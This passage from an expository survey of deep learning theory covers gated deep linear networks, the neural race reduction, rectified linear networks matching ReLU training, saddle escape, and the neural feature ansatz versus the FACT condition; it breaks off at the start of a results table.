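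The intermediate labels make learning much easier because they specify useful features that the network would otherwise have to discover. Daniely notes that the top label could be a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn efficiently from that label alone. Daniely also acknowledges that real training examples usually come with only one of their labels and hopes that later work will handle this case.

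Within each layer, only the outer weights train, and the inner weights stay at their random initial values. The activation function has to be bounded, which excludes ReLU. With a million examples, the theorem requires more than 500 layers for each level of the hierarchy, even with the most favourable constants. The required width includes the factor n^(2K), where n is the number of labels and K measures how complex each step is, and this factor is a trillion for 100 labels and K = 3.

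### Selecting features layer by layer

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified model of feature learning that needs neither intermediate labels nor a known hierarchy. They call it Neural LoFi. Let z(x) be the list of features that the network has built so far, starting with the raw input. The next layer depends on the average of y z(x), which measures how each feature correlates with the label, and on the label-weighted moment operator

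C = average of y z(x) z(x)ᵀ,

which does the same for products of two features.

The operator helps with XOR on two of d coordinates. The average of yx is zero, but the product x₁x₂ always equals −y, so C has an entry of −1 for the pair (1, 2) and, with unlimited data, zeros everywhere else. Its only eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the directions x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, which are the ones a ReLU network needs. With n examples, noise adds eigenvalues of order √(d/n), so these two directions can be distinguished from the noise once n is well above d. This agrees with Glasgow's result for trained ReLU networks.

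Neural LoFi keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, passes the corresponding features through a random nonlinear layer, and repeats the procedure on the output. It then fits a linear classifier to the last layer's features.

The connection to gradient descent depends on initializing each layer with far smaller weights than the layer below. The layers then learn one after another, and the neurons within a layer barely affect each other. Early in training, the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow like e^(cλt), where c is a constant, so the directions with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate. This initialization in effect gives the neurons the independence they already have in a network with one hidden layer.

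Dandi and colleagues argue that depth helps when each step of a task is simple in terms of the features already learned. In one of their synthetic tasks, the label depends on a quadratic function of √d hidden variables, each of which is a quadratic function of the d inputs. Neural LoFi learns this task from about d^2.5 examples (100,000 when d = 100), whereas a method with fixed features needs at least about d⁴ (100 million) to do better than guessing.

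They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the task of telling animals from vehicles:

- Neural LoFi made fewer errors than ridge regression and networks with random features.
- It matched or beat ordinary gradient descent when there was little data. With more data, it did so only against networks at an early stage of training.
- Its features became more similar to those of a four-layer network during the early part of that network's training. Later the similarity levelled off or fell.
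- The theory predicted roughly how many examples it would take for individual directions to emerge from the noise.
- In a convolutional version, the first layer's filters included detectors for colours and edges.

The prediction about individual directions is the most impressive of these results because it concerns particular features on real images. But it applies to Neural LoFi's own features, and the link to ordinary training holds only for the early stages. Dandi and colleagues present the method as a tractable surrogate for deep learning and leave its long-term behaviour open. The method also ignores correlations among three or more features. Its derivation uses a Taylor expansion of the activation function around zero, where a ReLU has a kink, so it doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks.

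### Leaving the first saddle

Other researchers keep the training of all layers together and study only its beginning. When all the weights are small, a network starts close to a saddle where every weight is zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long it takes to leave. The answer depends on how many layers start small, r, and not on the total depth. If those layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1, the time is proportional to

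- 1, for r = 1;
- ln(1/ε), for r = 2;
- ε^−(r−2), for r of 3 or more.

For ε = 0.001 and ignoring constants, these times are 1, 7, 1,000 and 1,000,000 for one, two, three and four small layers. The same exponents hold in deep linear networks because the theory requires a smooth activation function, such as tanh, and the preactivations stay so small during the escape that the function is almost a straight line. So although the network has finite width and can have any depth, it behaves like a linear one in this phase. The theory also requires the label to be correlated with the input itself, which rules out XOR.

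A ReLU doesn't become linear near zero, since shrinking its input only shrinks its output by the same factor. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* deals with this by using the fact that, in a network with L weight matrices and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^L. Near zero, the direction of the weights therefore changes much faster than their size, as in early alignment. But this is the direction of all the network's weights together, so the problem no longer splits into one small problem per neuron.

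The paper's main theorem describes the direction in which the network can escape fastest. Along this direction, deeper layers are closer to rank one, meaning that all their neurons respond to nearly the same combination of inputs. In layer ℓ, every singular value after the first is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). The ReLUs also have less effect in deeper layers, because most of the signal that reaches them is positive. The first few layers can behave differently. For one dataset in the paper, the first weight matrix has rank two and all the others have rank one.

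The theorem allows ReLUs, finite width, many layers and arbitrary data, so it makes none of the four assumptions, but it guarantees only a weak effect. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value accounts for all but at most 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the sum of squared singular values, where c depends on the data and the speed of escape. If c = 1, this bound is below 100% only after layer 81 and is still about 8% at layer 10,000. Real networks may have a much stronger bias towards rank one, but the theorem doesn't prove that, or that gradient descent takes the fastest direction. It also applies only while the output is small.

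Bantzis, Simon and Jacot conjecture that, for the rest of training, deep ReLU networks move between saddles of increasing bottleneck rank. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest number k for which one can reduce the input to k numbers and then calculate the output from them. If a network has a single output, its bottleneck rank is never more than one, because the output itself can serve as the intermediate number. So even if the conjecture is true, the rank alone can't distinguish the stages by which such a network learns a task like XOR.

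## Can a ReLU network be matched by a gated linear network that can be solved?

Tinaz and colleagues needed a special argument to control gate switching in a network with just two neurons. Jarvis and colleagues instead specified the gates in advance. They looked for gates that make a network of linear parts train in the same way as a given ReLU network, then solved the equations for the linear parts.

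### Gated deep linear networks

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced the gated deep linear network (GDLN), the kind of network this approach relies on. A GDLN consists of layers joined by weight matrices in any arrangement without loops. Each layer and each connection has a gate, and there are no activation functions. Each training example consists of an input, a desired output and a list of gate values. Training changes the weights but not the gates.

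A path is a route from input to output, and it is open for an example if all the gates along it are on. If each path has its own hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = Σ_p g_p(x) B_p A_p x,

where g_p(x) is 1 if path p is open for x and 0 otherwise, and A_p and B_p are the path's two weight matrices. Each path is linear, but the network as a whole can be nonlinear because different paths are open for different inputs.

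Gradient flow gives

τ dA_p/dt = B_pᵀE_p and τ dB_p/dt = E_pA_pᵀ, with E_p = C_p − Σⱼ BⱼAⱼKⱼ_p.

Here C_p is the average of g_p(x) yxᵀ, and Kⱼ_p is the average of gⱼ(x) g_p(x) xxᵀ. The gates appear only inside these averages, and otherwise the equations are those of a deep linear network. In effect, each path trains only on the examples for which it is open. Another path can influence it only through examples for which both are open.

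A GDLN can solve XOR with four paths, each open for one of the four inputs. For the input (1, −1), whose label is 1, C_p is ¼(1, −1), with a singular value of √2/4, or about 0.35. No two paths are open for the same example, so each path learns independently and follows the S-shaped curve of a single mode in a linear network. Saxe and colleagues found that the loss curve from this solution was very similar to those from ten training runs of a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and small initial weights.

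### The neural race

In larger GDLNs, several paths can share a weight matrix. Solving the equations then requires two assumptions:

1. The matrices C_p and Kⱼ_p share singular vectors, so one choice of input and output directions makes all of them diagonal.
2. The weights are aligned with those directions.

Each mode then has its own equations. If b_e is the strength that connection e gives to a mode, then

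τ db_e/dt = Σ_p (b_p/b_e)(s_p − Σⱼ bⱼdⱼ_p).

The first sum runs over the paths that use connection e, and the second over all the paths that end at the same output as p. Here b_p is the product of the strengths along path p, so b_p/b_e is the product without the strength of e. The numbers s_p and dⱼ_p are the mode's entries in C_p and Kⱼ_p. Saxe and colleagues call this the neural race reduction.

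For a balanced two-layer path that shares nothing with the other paths, this is the equation for a linear network's mode with an extra factor d, the input variance: τ db/dt = 2b(s − db). For whitened inputs, d is 1. The factor changes the mode's final strength to s/d but doesn't affect its initial growth rate.

A connection learns faster if its paths have strong input-output correlations or if many paths use it. Saxe and colleagues illustrated the second effect with a routing task with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. For each example, the gates select one input group and one output group, while a shared middle layer is always on. With seven groups of each kind, all 49 routes use the middle weight matrix, but only seven use any one input matrix. The middle matrix therefore learns faster, and its singular values change √7 ≈ 2.6 times as much as those of the input and output matrices.

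A network could also solve this task with a separate path for each route. With ten groups of each kind, the rate factor in the middle layer's equation is 0.01 for separate paths and 1 for fully shared ones. In the outer layers, it is 0.01 for separate paths and 0.1 for shared ones. If the same network contains both solutions, they compete to reduce the error, which is why this is called a race. The shared solution reduces the error first and leaves little for the separate paths to learn.

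Sharing lets the network handle routes it has never trained on. In a simulation with seven groups, the network trained on 28 of the 49 routes and then predicted correctly on the other 21. Saxe and colleagues found similar behaviour on transformed versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 routes. The networks handled new routes almost perfectly once they had trained on about 40% of all routes, but only if the initial weights were small.

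The race may also depend on the size of the training steps, since the theory assumes gradient flow. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks with several paths and reports that large steps restore symmetry.

### Copying a ReLU network's gates

A rectified linear network (ReLN) is a GDLN that gives the same output as a particular ReLU network, for every training example and throughout training. Every ReLU network has one, because we can build a GDLN with the same neurons and weights and switch each neuron on or off whenever the corresponding ReLU neuron switches.

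This construction proves very little, because we have to train the ReLU network before we can copy its gates, and the copy may need as many paths as the network has neurons. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that such a copy would be no easier to interpret than the original.

Matching a ReLU network with a gated linear one is useful when many neurons share a gating pattern, meaning they are on for the same training examples. We can merge these neurons into one path, which trains like a linear network as long as the pattern stays fixed. If a network with 700 neurons uses only four patterns, four linear networks can describe it. Jarvis and colleagues therefore looked for ReLNs with as few patterns as possible.

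### Nonlinear learning when a linear solution exists

Jarvis and colleagues' first example is XOR with a third coordinate, which is Δ when the label is 1 and −Δ when the label is −1. If Δ is zero, the task is ordinary XOR. If Δ is positive, the linear function x₃/Δ gives every label. A ReLU network can learn this linear solution or one that solves XOR from the first two coordinates, and they wanted to know which it would learn.

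They considered two GDLNs. The first has one path for the two positive examples and another for the two negative ones. Averaging the inputs (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ) cancels the XOR coordinates, so only the third coordinate contributes to C_p. The singular value of C_p is s = Δ/2, and the network learns the linear solution. The second has four paths, each open for one example, so nothing cancels and s is a quarter of the input's length, √(2 + Δ²)/4.

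| Δ | s with two paths (linear solution) | s with four paths (XOR solution) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.612 |

The larger s is, the faster the network learns. The two speeds are equal when Δ/2 = √(2 + Δ²)/4, which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. (For the four-path network, the paper prints a value of d that is a quarter of the correct one, but this doesn't affect the crossover.)

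Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons over a range of Δ values. The loss curves closely matched those of whichever GDLN learned faster. When Δ was below about 0.82, the networks learned a nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available. A preference for simple functions would not predict this, unless we define "simple" as "quick to learn".

The crossover is gradual. At Δ = 0.9, the linear solution grows only 7% faster than the XOR solution. By the time the linear solution has grown ten-million-fold, the XOR solution has grown about 3.3-million-fold, so a network could learn a mixture of the two. Smaller initial weights would make the switch sharper because they give the faster solution more time to outgrow the slower one.

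The Alternating Gradient Flows method of Kunin and colleagues gives the same crossover if we ignore the time that neurons spend turning. A dormant neuron has a utility of Δ/4 if it points along the third coordinate and √(2 + Δ²)/8 if it points along a single example. These utilities are equal at Δ = √(2/3). The method doesn't need externally supplied gates, because it tracks the neurons as they turn towards these directions.

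### A task with contexts

In the second, larger example, the network has to list the properties of eight items, each in three contexts, so there are 24 training examples. The input has one entry for each item and one for each context. The entries for the current item and context are 1, and the rest are 0. This one-hot encoding contains no information about which items are similar.

Some properties apply in every context and form a hierarchy. For example, all the items are alive, but only the animals can move and only the birds have feathers. Each of the other properties applies in just one context. A network without ReLUs can't learn these context-specific properties, because it can only add a number for the item to a number for the context, and the correct output depends on the combination of item and context.

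Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 700 neurons. They matched it with a ReLN that has four paths:

- a common path, which is always open;
- three context paths, each open in two of the three contexts.

The common path learns as much as a linear network can, and the context paths correct what it gets wrong. Suppose that half of the items have a certain property in context 1 and none has it in the other two contexts. For an item that has it, the correct outputs in the three contexts are 1, 0 and 0. The best linear network outputs 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the remaining errors are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The context paths can remove them as follows:

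| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common path | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Path for contexts 1 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | off |
| Path for contexts 1 and 3 | 1/6 | off | 1/6 |
| Path for contexts 2 and 3 | off | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No path handles only context 1. The path for contexts 2 and 3 subtracts an output that the other paths wrongly add. Removing one path would cause errors in two contexts.

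The ReLN's loss curve and its outputs at selected times closely matched those of the ReLU network. Jarvis and colleagues also mapped each network's hidden layer, placing inputs with similar activations close together, and the two maps were nearly identical. They concluded that the ReLU network has no neurons specific to a single context.

Neuroscientists say that neurons have mixed selectivity when they respond to combinations of variables. Jarvis and colleagues call the pattern in their network structured mixed selectivity, because the neurons fall into a few groups with consistent roles. Someone who inspected a single neuron might conclude that it had learned nothing orderly, since it is active in two contexts and affects properties that belong to all three. We can see the order only by looking at the groups together, which matters for attempts to interpret networks by finding one concept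 per neuron.

The task comes from research on how children learn about the world. *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) used it to reproduce six patterns seen in human learning. For instance, the network learned broad distinctions before fine ones, and partway through training it wrongly predicted that all birds can fly. After training, it could learn a new property of one item in one context and extend that property to similar items in the same context.

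### Are these the only possible gates?

If other gates could produce the same loss curve, a match wouldn't show how the ReLU network works. Jarvis and colleagues present a proof that the gates are unique, apart from symmetries such as renumbering the neurons. The proof works by elimination, and some steps are weaker than others.

Jarvis and colleagues first narrow down the gating patterns a ReLU neuron can have. On this task, a neuron's preactivation is the sum of one weight for the item and one for the context. With two items and two contexts, the preactivations for (item 1, context 1) and (item 2, context 2) therefore have the same sum as those for (item 1, context 2) and (item 2, context 1), so a neuron can't be on for both inputs in one pair and off for both in the other. They conclude that each useful neuron must either gate by context alone or be on for a single input.

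This conclusion doesn't follow. A neuron with weights of 1 and −½ for the two items, and the same weights for the two contexts, has preactivations of 2, ½, ½ and −1. It is therefore on for three of the four inputs, which fits neither description. Such patterns may play no part in training, but the argument doesn't exclude them.

Jarvis and colleagues next prove that removing an input feature or an output from a path's dataset can't increase its largest singular value, so a path that uses all the features and outputs learns at least as fast as one that doesn't. Removing examples doesn't speed up the common path either, because all the numbers involved are positive. They conclude that the common path is the fastest possible and that paths for single inputs are too slow to matter.

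Each of the other paths must be open in either one context or two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both options to decide between them. The GDLN with two-context paths matched the ReLU network, while the one with single-context paths learned more slowly and didn't match it. When they trained all six context paths together with the common path, the single-context paths stayed inactive.

Singular values alone can't settle this last step. Once the common path has finished learning, its remaining errors for each item add up to zero over the three contexts. The matrix C_p for a path open in contexts 2 and 3 is then the negative of the matrix for a path open only in context 1, so the two have the same singular values and the race is a tie by the usual criterion. The advantage of the two-context paths must come from something else, such as how much they grow while the common path is still learning.

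So the uniqueness result is partly numerical, and it holds only among the patterns considered. It also concerns only the loss, and Jarvis and colleagues point out that matching the loss is a weaker condition than matching the outputs. The comparisons of outputs and hidden layers make it more likely that the gates are right, but don't prove it.

### More contexts

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and five contexts, using the same hierarchy of properties in each context. With k contexts, the matching ReLN had a common path and k context paths. Each context path was open in all contexts but one, so its neurons were active in two thirds of the contexts when k = 3 and in four fifths when k = 5.

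The symmetry between contexts makes it possible to solve the equations completely. Each mode in a context path follows

τ db/dt = 2b(s − bd/(k − 1))

and ends at (k − 1)s/d. Without other paths it would end at s/d. The context paths partly cancel one another's outputs, so each has to grow k − 1 times as strong. The resulting loss curves matched those of the ReLU networks.

It is less clear why the networks learn these particular paths. Jarvis and colleagues attribute this to learning speed, since neurons reused across contexts learn from more examples. But once the common path has finished learning, a path open in h of the k contexts has a singular value proportional to √(h(k − h)/k). With four contexts, this is 15% larger for a path open in two contexts than for one open in three. Singular values at that stage would therefore favour paths open in half the contexts over those open in all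 but one.

### Two hidden layers

A second hidden layer allows gating patterns that a single layer cannot produce, because its neurons can respond to combinations of item and context. Jarvis and colleagues found that the network made little use of these extra patterns. Every neuron in the first hidden layer was on for every input, so this layer acted linearly. The second layer again had a common path and three context paths, each open in two contexts.

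The timing was less predictable than with one hidden layer. Jarvis and colleagues trained both the ReLU network and the GDLN 100 times, and the loss curves varied from run to run. The weights align with the data's singular vectors at different times in different runs, and the context paths never align perfectly. This violates the theory's second assumption. The common path emerged after about 500 passes through the data, and the context paths only after about 12,000.

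Jarvis and colleagues compared the most typical run of each kind of network. The plateaus and drops in the two runs matched closely, as did the outputs on the plateaus. The 100 runs also varied in similar ways for both kinds of network. So the GDLN still reproduces the ReLU network's behaviour, but we have to simulate the GDLN because the solved equations no longer give the loss curve. We also learn little from the example about how networks build features out of other features, because the first hidden layer doesn't compute any nonlinear features.

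### Finding the gates

In these examples, Jarvis and colleagues knew the structure of the task and could propose suitable gates. For other tasks, they suggest a simple algorithm:

1. Train the ReLU network several times and record which neurons are on for each example, at regular intervals.
2. Group neurons with similar patterns by k-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters.
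3. Use the average pattern of each cluster as the gates of one path.
4. Try different numbers of clusters, and stop where adding more hardly improves the match with the ReLU network.

On the task with three contexts, this method recovered the correct gates with four clusters. With fewer clusters, some averages fell between 0 and 1, a sign that the algorithm had merged neurons with different patterns. The method also has trouble if neurons change their patterns during training.

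The algorithm needs a trained ReLU network, so it can explain what a network has learned but can't predict it. The explanation is still useful, because four linear paths are much easier to understand than 700 neurons. But a theory of feature learning should also predict which gates will emerge from the data and the initial weights.

### What replaces the four assumptions

Jarvis and colleagues introduce no assumptions beyond those of GDLN theory, but their examples depend on other favourable conditions.

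**Linearity.** The ReLN is nonlinear in its input, but all the nonlinearity is in the gates, which the theory takes as given. In the examples with one hidden layer, the gates stay fixed from the start of training. A real ReLU network starts with random gates that can change as its neurons' weight vectors change direction. In the context task, the initial weights had a scale of only 10⁻⁷, so the gates probably changed while the output was close to zero, with almost no effect on the loss. With larger initial weights, gates could switch while the loss was falling, and fixed gates might no longer give a good match.

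**Unstructured inputs.** The work drops this assumption most convincingly, because the hierarchy and the contexts determine what the network learns. But the datasets are tiny, with four examples in the XOR task and 24 in the three-context task. The one-hot inputs also help make the correlation matrices share singular vectors. Without shared singular vectors, the equations would contain an extra matrix and be harder to solve. Each training set includes every possible combination of item and context, so we can't learn from these results how many examples a network needs to predict new ones well.

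**Infinite width.** The networks are finite but large for their tasks. The network in the three-context task has about 29 hidden neurons per training example. Each path needs at least as many neurons as its dataset has modes, and the random initial weights must supply neurons for every path. A network with few neurons might lack some paths and get stuck, as two-neuron networks can when their output weights have the same sign.

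**One hidden layer.** Jarvis and colleagues only partly dropped the assumption of a single hidden layer, because with two hidden layers the weights don't align as the theory requires. In their conference slides, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) list finite size, structured data and ReLUs, but not depth, as the properties that distinguish their approach from earlier theories. They describe the training of the deeper networks as "inconsistent".

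### Other ways to separate gates from linear weights

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave each neuron two weight vectors, u and w. The neuron outputs w·x when u·x is at least zero, and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron is the special case in which u = w. They drew the gate vectors u at random and kept them fixed, which turned training into linear regression on random features.

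They proved that, for random inputs, such a network can fit m examples in d dimensions with about m/d neurons, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound they cite for ordinary networks was about m²/d. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the two bounds give 10 and 100,000 neurons, ignoring those factors. Ten is close to the minimum possible, since ten neurons with 1,000 weights each have just enough weights to fit 10,000 labels.

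Fiat and colleagues also proved that the best network with random gates does nearly as well as the best ReLU network in the lazy regime, where weights stay close to their initial values and so few gates switch. They don't claim that the two kinds of network are equivalent, and they note that sharing one vector between gate and output can sometimes steer training in a better direction. Fixed random gates can't adapt to the task, whereas Jarvis and colleagues chose their gates to match a network that had learned features.

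A third possibility is to train the gates separately. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses one deep linear network to set the gates and a second set of weights to compute the output. Each gate, even in the later layers, depends on which side of a flat boundary the input is on. The region in which a path is open therefore has a simple shape, whereas in a deep ReLU network it can consist of several separate pieces.

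Yadav and colleagues compared these networks on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional architecture with five layers:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 96.3% | 72.2% |
| Network with separately trained gates | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| Deep linear network | 42.3% | 40.8% |

Separating the gates from the output weights therefore did not reduce test accuracy, although in a larger architecture, the gated networks did slightly worse than ReLU networks. Letting the gates learn mattered more. On a simple regression task with inputs on a circle, a version with fixed random gates needed more than 2,000 training steps to reach a loss that the other networks reached sooner. But if the gates change during training, the effective dataset of each path changes too, and the neural race reduction no longer applies.

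*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) also uses explicit gates, each multiplying the output of a linear module. The paper points out that an ordinary linear network with one hidden layer could represent the same structure if it is wide enough, with the strengths of the second layer's modes acting as gates. It leaves open whether training would find this solution.

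A ReLU network's own gates may also settle late in training. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, relied on this possibility to study grokking, in which a network starts to predict new data well only long after it has fitted its training data. They proved that in deep linear networks with weight decay, under certain conditions on the late stage of training, the time needed to reduce the training loss to ε grows only like log(1/ε). The time needed for the weights to settle into a simpler, lower-rank form grows faster, like a power of the required precision. The network can therefore fit its training data long before it learns a simple rule.

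Tan and colleagues used a frozen-gate reduction to apply this to ReLU networks. As long as each training example's activation pattern stays fixed, the network's output for that example is the input multiplied by the weight matrices with the inactive neurons removed, plus a constant if there are biases. This is exact for any finite width and any number of layers. But different examples can have different patterns, so the network may still be nonlinear across the dataset, and the theorems for a single linear network carry over only under further conditions.

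Tan and colleagues assume without proof that the gates stabilise. They trained ReLU networks to add numbers modulo 113 and observed that an approximate measure of rank fell late in training, as the linear theory would suggest. They treat this as qualitative support. The reduction also doesn't cover the earlier period, when the gates are still changing.

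## Are the simplified theories accurate enough for networks used in practice?

Jarvis and colleagues matched ReLU networks closely, but only on tasks with a few dozen training examples. Practical networks can have billions of weights, and hardly anyone needs to know how each one changes during training. A simplified theory may be good enough if it predicts the right quantities with small errors.

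### The case for a theory of averages

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and that it will resemble the branches of physics known as mechanics. The theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, and typical rather than worst-case behaviour, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". The two-neuron network of Tinaz and colleagues and the context task of Jarvis and colleagues both fit that description, so Simon and colleagues aren't promising an exact theory of finite ReLU networks.

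The evidence includes solvable models, infinite limits and simple laws that researchers found by measurement. One of these laws concerns the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. When networks train on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η (200 for η = 0.01) and stays there. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation for why it rises in realistic nonlinear networks.

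Similarly, scaling laws describe how the loss of large models falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights and the computation, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents. These laws suggest that there is something simple to explain, but that is weaker evidence than an explanation would be. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, the first of which is the lack of a framework for models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights.

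### Objections and critics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. For example, μP is used to tune large models. This is their answer to the objection that theorists understand only models far simpler than a language model. They also address the objection that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large trained networks are a recent object of study, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.

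Another objection is that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, and a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to show it. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the reverse-engineering of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They think all three are necessary.

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that the classical theories rest on mistaken assumptions and study unhelpful limits, and that a useful theory will probably have to build on singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach based on the geometry of the loss. Another critic reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues sceptically, then partly recanted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post credits mean-field theory and the work behind μP with cumulative progress and with predictions that held up in practice,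 but it still calls a theory that explains which features networks learn "far from established".

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) takes a similar view of the whole field. Each theory describes a real mechanism under its own assumptions, so a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining its features. The success of μP has the same limitation, since knowing the best learning rate for a large model doesn't tell us what the model will learn. A fairer test is whether any simple law describes the features that networks learn from real data.

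### The neural feature ansatz

The best-known candidate is the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). It relates two matrices. The first is W₁ᵀW₁, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the first-layer neurons, which records the input directions in which the weights are large. The second is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ.

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input coordinate, so the leading eigenvectors of G are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Under the ansatz, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to G^α after training, for some positive power α. A similar relation should hold in later layers, with each layer's input in place of x.

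It isn't obvious why this should be true of a ReLU network. With one hidden layer, the gradient is Σᵢ vᵢgᵢ(x)wᵢ, which gives

G = Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼpᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼᵀ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of inputs for which neurons i and j are both on. W₁ᵀW₁ contains no output weights, no gates and no terms that mix different neurons.

In a deep linear network, the relation follows from the conservation law. If the layers start balanced, W₂ᵀW₂ always equals W₁W₁ᵀ, so with one hidden layer

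G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

and α is ½. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that α is 1/L for a linear network with L weight matrices. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast, so the relation still holds in the long run.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed the ansatz and tested it on nonlinear networks. For four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation between G and the first-layer matrix ranged from 0.970 (detecting neckties) to 0.998 (detecting smiles). They also trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data, and the median correlations were above 0.85. In those tests they started the first layer near zero and subtracted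 the initial weights before comparing, so the correlations measure what training added.

The matrices can show what a network relies on. One network recognised lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but its first-layer matrix highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, but by 27.2 points when they replaced the eyes.

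### How the ansatz fails

The agreement is usually imperfect. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and that it depends on the initial weights, architecture, dataset and training procedure. A high similarity can also be misleading. In one of Tansley and colleagues' five-layer linear networks, the cosine similarity was already 0.915 before training.

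Tansley and colleagues also found a ReLU counterexample that needs only two neurons. The target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the inputs are spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two neurons and no biases can represent this target only with input weights along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so W₁ᵀW₁ has zeros off the diagonal. Each neuron is on for half of the inputs and both are on for a quarter, which gives

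G = ¼ [2 1; 1 2].

The overlap between the gates produces the entries of 1. No positive power of G removes them, so the ansatz fails even though the network is exactly right. Yet for α = ½ the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.97, and the Pearson correlation between their entries, the kind of measure Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1. (Such a perfect score is easy to get with matrices this small.)

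The ansatz can also fail for one network and hold for another that computes the same function. Adding a third neuron with input weights (0.605, 0.605) and an output weight of zero changes neither the output nor G, but it makes W₁ᵀW₁ exactly proportional to G^½.

In larger ReLU networks, the ansatz may get the directions right but not the sizes. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) compares how much of G and how much of the weights lie in the low-dimensional subspace relevant to the task. In long training runs, the share was 83–90% for G but only 29–50% for the weights. The shares would be equal if the two matrices were proportional. The comparison covers only α = 1, so another power might fit better.

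*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies several causes of such mismatches in finite-width nonlinear networks, of which the gates are only one.

### An exact condition at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a condition that they could prove. Suppose a one-hidden-layer network trains with weight decay of strength λ until its weights stop moving. The force from the data on each neuron then balances the weight decay:

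λwᵢ = average of r(x) vᵢ gᵢ(x) x.

Multiplying by wᵢ and adding up the neurons gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = (1/λ) × average of r(x) ∇f(x) xᵀ.

The right-hand side, called FACT, is the proposed alternative to G. It weights each gradient by the remaining error and pairs that gradient with the input rather than with itself. The general version covers any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and has no power α to adjust.

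FACT generally matched the weights at the end of training better than G did in tests on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

They also constructed a task on which the ansatz fails badly. The target is τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with τ = 0.02, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate G. But the network uses most of its weights to represent x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger. After training, G had a cosine similarity of less than 0.068 with the weight matrix, while FACT had 0.994. The network used squared activations, not ReLUs, but the example shows how an average over the data can hide a feature that matters only on rare inputs.

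FACT requires weight decay. Its correlation with the weights is also poor for most of training and rises sharply only near the end, so it doesn't describe the order in which features appear. A more fundamental limit is that we need the trained network to calculate either FACT or G, so both describe features that already exist.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a way to use the ansatz without a neural network. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel method to the data, calculates G for the result, rescales the inputs with a power of G, and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared versions of this method on 120 tabular datasets:

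| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | 83.71% |
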